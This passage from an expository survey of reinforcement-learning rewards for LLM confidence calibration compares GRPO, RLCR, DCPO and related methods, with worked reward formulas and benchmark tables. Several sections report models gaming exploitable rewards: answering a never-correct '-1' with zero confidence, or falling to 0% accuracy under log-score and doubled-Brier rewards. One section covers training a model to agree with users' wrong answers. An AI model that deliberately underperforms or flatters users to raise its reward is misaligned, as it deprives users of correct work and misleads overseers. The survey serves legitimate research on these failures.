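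Ma and colleagues base their claim that GRPO worsens calibration on another figure, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this figure cannot exceed the expected calibration error (ECE), because it sums only some of the same terms. The reported figure is larger, so they probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, those groups may have become more overconfident but smaller, which would be weaker evidence of harm than the paper suggests.

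Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar decline among answers to the same question. As GRPO raised accuracy, correct answers less often had lower perplexity than wrong ones. They explain this by showing that the GRPO update increases the average gap in log-probability between correct and wrong answers, not the number of pairs in the right order. For example, if three pairs each start with a gap of 0.1 in favour of the correct answer and end with gaps of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.1, the average gap doubles, but two pairs are now in the wrong order. Their method gives the most weight to pairs that are in the wrong order or nearly so. It improved the ranking by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's.

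### What the decision token shows

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised training. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured a model's confidence as the probability of the token that gives its decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

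On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, supervised training reduced the largest model's calibration error from 16.8 to 6.0 percentage points and raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. GRPO raised accuracy more, to 83.8%, but reduced the error only to 14.8 points. This 2.0-point reduction is smaller than the 3.3-point gain in accuracy, so the model's confidence did not fall.

Besides being trained differently, the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, while the supervised models decided at once. Two further tests suggest that reasoning first matters. In one, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question before training the models. Depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the samples, whether or not the decision was right. GRPO can only strengthen outputs that a model produces, so it had almost no moderately confident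 answers to reinforce.

In the other test, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore repeats the reasoning's conclusion, whether or not it is right. They conclude that the token carries no information about confidence.

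### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

Some rewards directly favour wrong answers. Human raters, for example, may prefer replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with their mistakes. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such training also damages calibration. Qwen3-8B received 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer placed in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and received 0.2 for hedging. It received up to 0.5 more for using words that express certainty.

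Calibration hardly changed, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). After a standard correction fitted on other questions, the model trained to agree had a lower error than the original model (0.042 compared with 0.060).

The result does not show that such rewards are harmless. Training lasted only 750 steps, a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and in a check done before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three cases. The MMLU test measured confidence in ordinary exam answers, not in answers a user had suggested.

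### Adding a score for confidence

If a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to score the confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which they presented at ICLR in 2026. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

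R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure long used to grade forecasts. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state the true probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

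RLCR does not teach a model to decline, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns a small positive reward, 0.0025 on average. But unlike with a right-or-wrong reward, the model should label the guess as 5% likely, so the user can decide whether to ignore it.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and so is the logarithmic score that underlies the cross-entropy loss. But adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward creates a loophole. The expected reward becomes

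p(1 + ln q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = p, so for any given answer the model again maximizes its expected reward by honestly reporting q = p. Substituting q = p gives an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The table compares the two rewards for an honest model.

| Chance of being correct | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
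|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log score, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns zero if the model gives it zero confidence. This is higher than the expected score of an honest attempt at any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right.

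Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, and report zero confidence. After training with RLCR, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. After training with the log score, it answered −1 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

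### Results on real questions

The main experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, so they show the effect of reward training without earlier post-training. Damani and colleagues trained one set of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often be uncertain. In the table, the "other tests" are six benchmarks that the models were not trained on. The classifier is a second network trained to predict whether the answers of the model rewarded for correctness alone were right.

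| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reward training hurts calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) did rise from 0.40 to 0.46 on tests other than HotpotQA, but it fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. However, the correctness-trained model's stated confidence was nearly always between 90% and 100%, so it had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

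RLCR removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests an error of 0.21 remained, so a user could not rely on the model's stated confidence for unfamiliar kinds of question. Calibration also varied between tests in ways the averages don't show. On CommonsenseQA, where all the models were right about 90% of the time, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it was about 90% confident in every answer.

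The results were similar after training on mathematics. RLCR and correctness-only training both reached about 73% accuracy on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.10 for RLCR and 0.26 for correctness-only training. On other subjects, their ECEs were 0.25 and 0.49, and RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR's clearest advantages over the classifier are therefore that it does better on unfamiliar questions and doesn't need a second network.

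Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis.

The finding about decision tokens also needs a qualification. Answer probabilities after reasoning can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, depending on the task. In one comparison, the average probability of the answer's tokens in the model trained only for correctness was far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. Its AUROC was still 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's, but only 0.52 on mathematics.

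### Which rewards a model can exploit

Damani and colleagues also tried the log score on HotpotQA, where the model did not collapse as it had in the guessing game. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They suspected that the loophole's effect depends on the data and model size.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out in general when the loophole exists. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Both are smooth functions. A model cannot gain by answering wrongly on purpose, or by misstating its confidence, if three conditions hold:

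- f never falls as q rises, and g never rises.
- Their slopes balance at every confidence level: q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) = 0.
- As q approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The balance condition makes honesty optimal because it sets the slope of the expected reward to zero where q equals p. An honest model's expected reward then changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). The last condition makes this difference start at zero or above, and the first keeps it from shrinking as p rises. A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward.

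RLCR meets the last condition exactly, since the rewards for correct and wrong answers both approach zero as q approaches zero. With the log score, the reward for a correct answer instead falls without limit, while the reward for a wrong one still approaches zero. Doubling the weight of the Brier term also breaks the condition, and the model then gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing whenever p is below 0.5.

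Tan and colleagues show that all such rewards, apart from constant offsets, can be built from the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed. RLCR is a simple case, whose reward is the exam score averaged over all thresholds, with low thresholds more common than high ones. If the examiner draws the threshold t at random, with density 2(1 − t), after the model has stated its confidence q, and counts the answer only if q is above t, then a correct answer earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one loses q², exactly as in RLCR.

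In experiments, exploitable rewards caused a 3-billion-parameter model to deliberately fail on real questions. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
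| Correctness, double Brier term | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost a much larger share of its correct answers on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On the original HotpotQA, with all paragraphs present, the log score lowered accuracy by only one point. The model could already answer about 65% of those questions, so it had less to gain from giving up.

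The last row shows that meeting the conditions does not guarantee good accuracy. Under the hybrid reward, a model gains nothing by failing deliberately, but accuracy on DeepMath still fell by 13 to 20 points. One likely reason is that the reward gives a weak incentive to improve on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 30% to 40% adds 0.10 to the expected reward when only correctness is rewarded, 0.07 under RLCR and about 0.04 under the hybrid.

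Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that have the same optimum but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. The choice of reward would make no difference at the optimum, so these models had not reached it.

### Training answers and confidence separately

RLCR gives a single reward for the whole reply, which affects both the answer and the stated confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If a model is overconfident, and its confident answers are more often right, then making right answers more probable also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. This does not contradict the proof for RLCR, because the best possible model can be both accurate and calibrated even if a training step that improves one sometimes worsens the other.

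Their method, DCPO, gives the reasoning and answer one reward and the confidence figure another, and each reward updates only its own tokens. The confidence reward is the negative distance between q and a target. One possible target is the answer's own correctness, 0 or 1. But for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected distance is then

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

which is smallest at q = 1. This is the same overconfidence that a right-or-wrong reward produces in the 60/40 question. Another target is the share of correct answers in the group sampled for the same problem. If three of eight are correct, the best q is 0.375 for all eight, which is honest about the problem but doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. DCPO mixes the two targets. As Tan and colleagues point out, the result is not a proper scoring rule, so the model does not necessarily gain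 by being calibrated.

Across the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Updating all tokens with a combined signal lowered DCPO's accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 0.258, which supports using separate signals for different tokens.

The evidence that RLCR itself reduces accuracy is mixed. Ma and colleagues emphasise the 2024 AIME, where GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. When both models had to state a confidence, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks, and its average was only 0.9 points lower. The drop was more consistent on programming problems, where RLCR scored 1.3 to 5.3 points below GRPO on all three benchmarks, while DCPO stayed within a point of GRPO.

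Yaldiz and colleagues use GRPO to train every token except the decision token, which gets a cross-entropy loss instead. The target for that loss is the chosen option if the decision was right and an even split among all options if it was wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the ECE by 4 to 8 points compared with GRPO, but calibration was still worse than after supervised training. Accuracy was unchanged for the smallest model but fell by 2.7 points for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest.

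The loss biases the model towards overconfidence. Suppose a model labels prompts as safe or unsafe and is right 60% of the time, and nothing indicates which decisions are wrong. The target probability for the chosen label is 1 when the label is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so the average target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Even perfect training would therefore leave the model 20 percentage points too confident. Yaldiz and colleagues split the target evenly between the two labels after a wrong decision so that the most probable label still agrees with the reasoning.

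Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, avoid any cost in accuracy by leaving the answers alone:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the starting model and measure how much their meanings vary.
2. Convert that measure into a probability of error, using questions with known answers.
3. Show the model a question with one fixed answer, and reward it for stating an uncertainty close to that probability.

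The training changes only a small set of added weights, which a program can switch on after the model has answered, so it cannot change accuracy. On factual questions like those in training, the ECE was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a version trained on the Brier score alone. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, the ECE was 3.15% and 33.28% respectively. The two versions had almost the same AUROC there, 66.7% and 66.9%, so they were about equally good at identifying wrong answers. The large difference in ECE came from their general level of confidence.

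### Stated confidence and the spread of answers

A model can state its uncertainty accurately and still give the same answer every time. On the 60/40 question, a calibrated RLCR model earns an expected reward of 0.6² = 0.36 for answering X and 0.4² = 0.16 for answering Y. The difference is 0.20, the same as under a right-or-wrong reward, so the objective favours dropping Y just as strongly. The optimal model always answers X and reports 60% confidence. This fixes the calibration of its stated confidence, but its output probabilities no longer show that Y was the alternative.

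A stated confidence may be enough for someone who wants one answer. A doctor who reads "60% sure" knows to check the diagnosis. The figure is less useful to someone who samples many answers to find a rare correct one, because it does not make the missing answers more likely to appear.

None of these papers on confidence rewards reports in its main results how many different answers a model gives to a question before and after training. Damani and colleagues come closest. They sampled 16 replies per question from the RLCR model and found that its stated confidence varied more across separate attempts than across repeated analyses of one fixed answer. They also added up the model's confidence in different answers when only one could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA and above 100% on two other tests, although RLCR came closer to 100% than correctness-only training did. Both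 measurements concern stated confidence and do not show how often the model gave each answer.

Indirect evidence suggests that some variety survives RLCR. Taking the most common of several sampled answers made the model more accurate, which could not happen if every sample gave the same answer. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence improved accuracy further. Without the same comparison for the base model, these results do not show how much variety training removed.

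Widening the decision token's distribution, as Yaldiz and colleagues do, does not restore the lost variety either. If the reasoning supports "Safe" and that token has a probability of 0.6, the model will still answer "Unsafe" 40% of the time. This makes the answers more varied without changing the variety of the reasoning behind them.

Jenane and colleagues' method preserves the spread of the model's answers because it does not train them. The stated uncertainty summarizes how much the starting model's answers vary, and anyone can still sample those answers. However, if earlier reward training has already narrowed the starting model's range of answers, the measured spread will be too low for some wrong answers.
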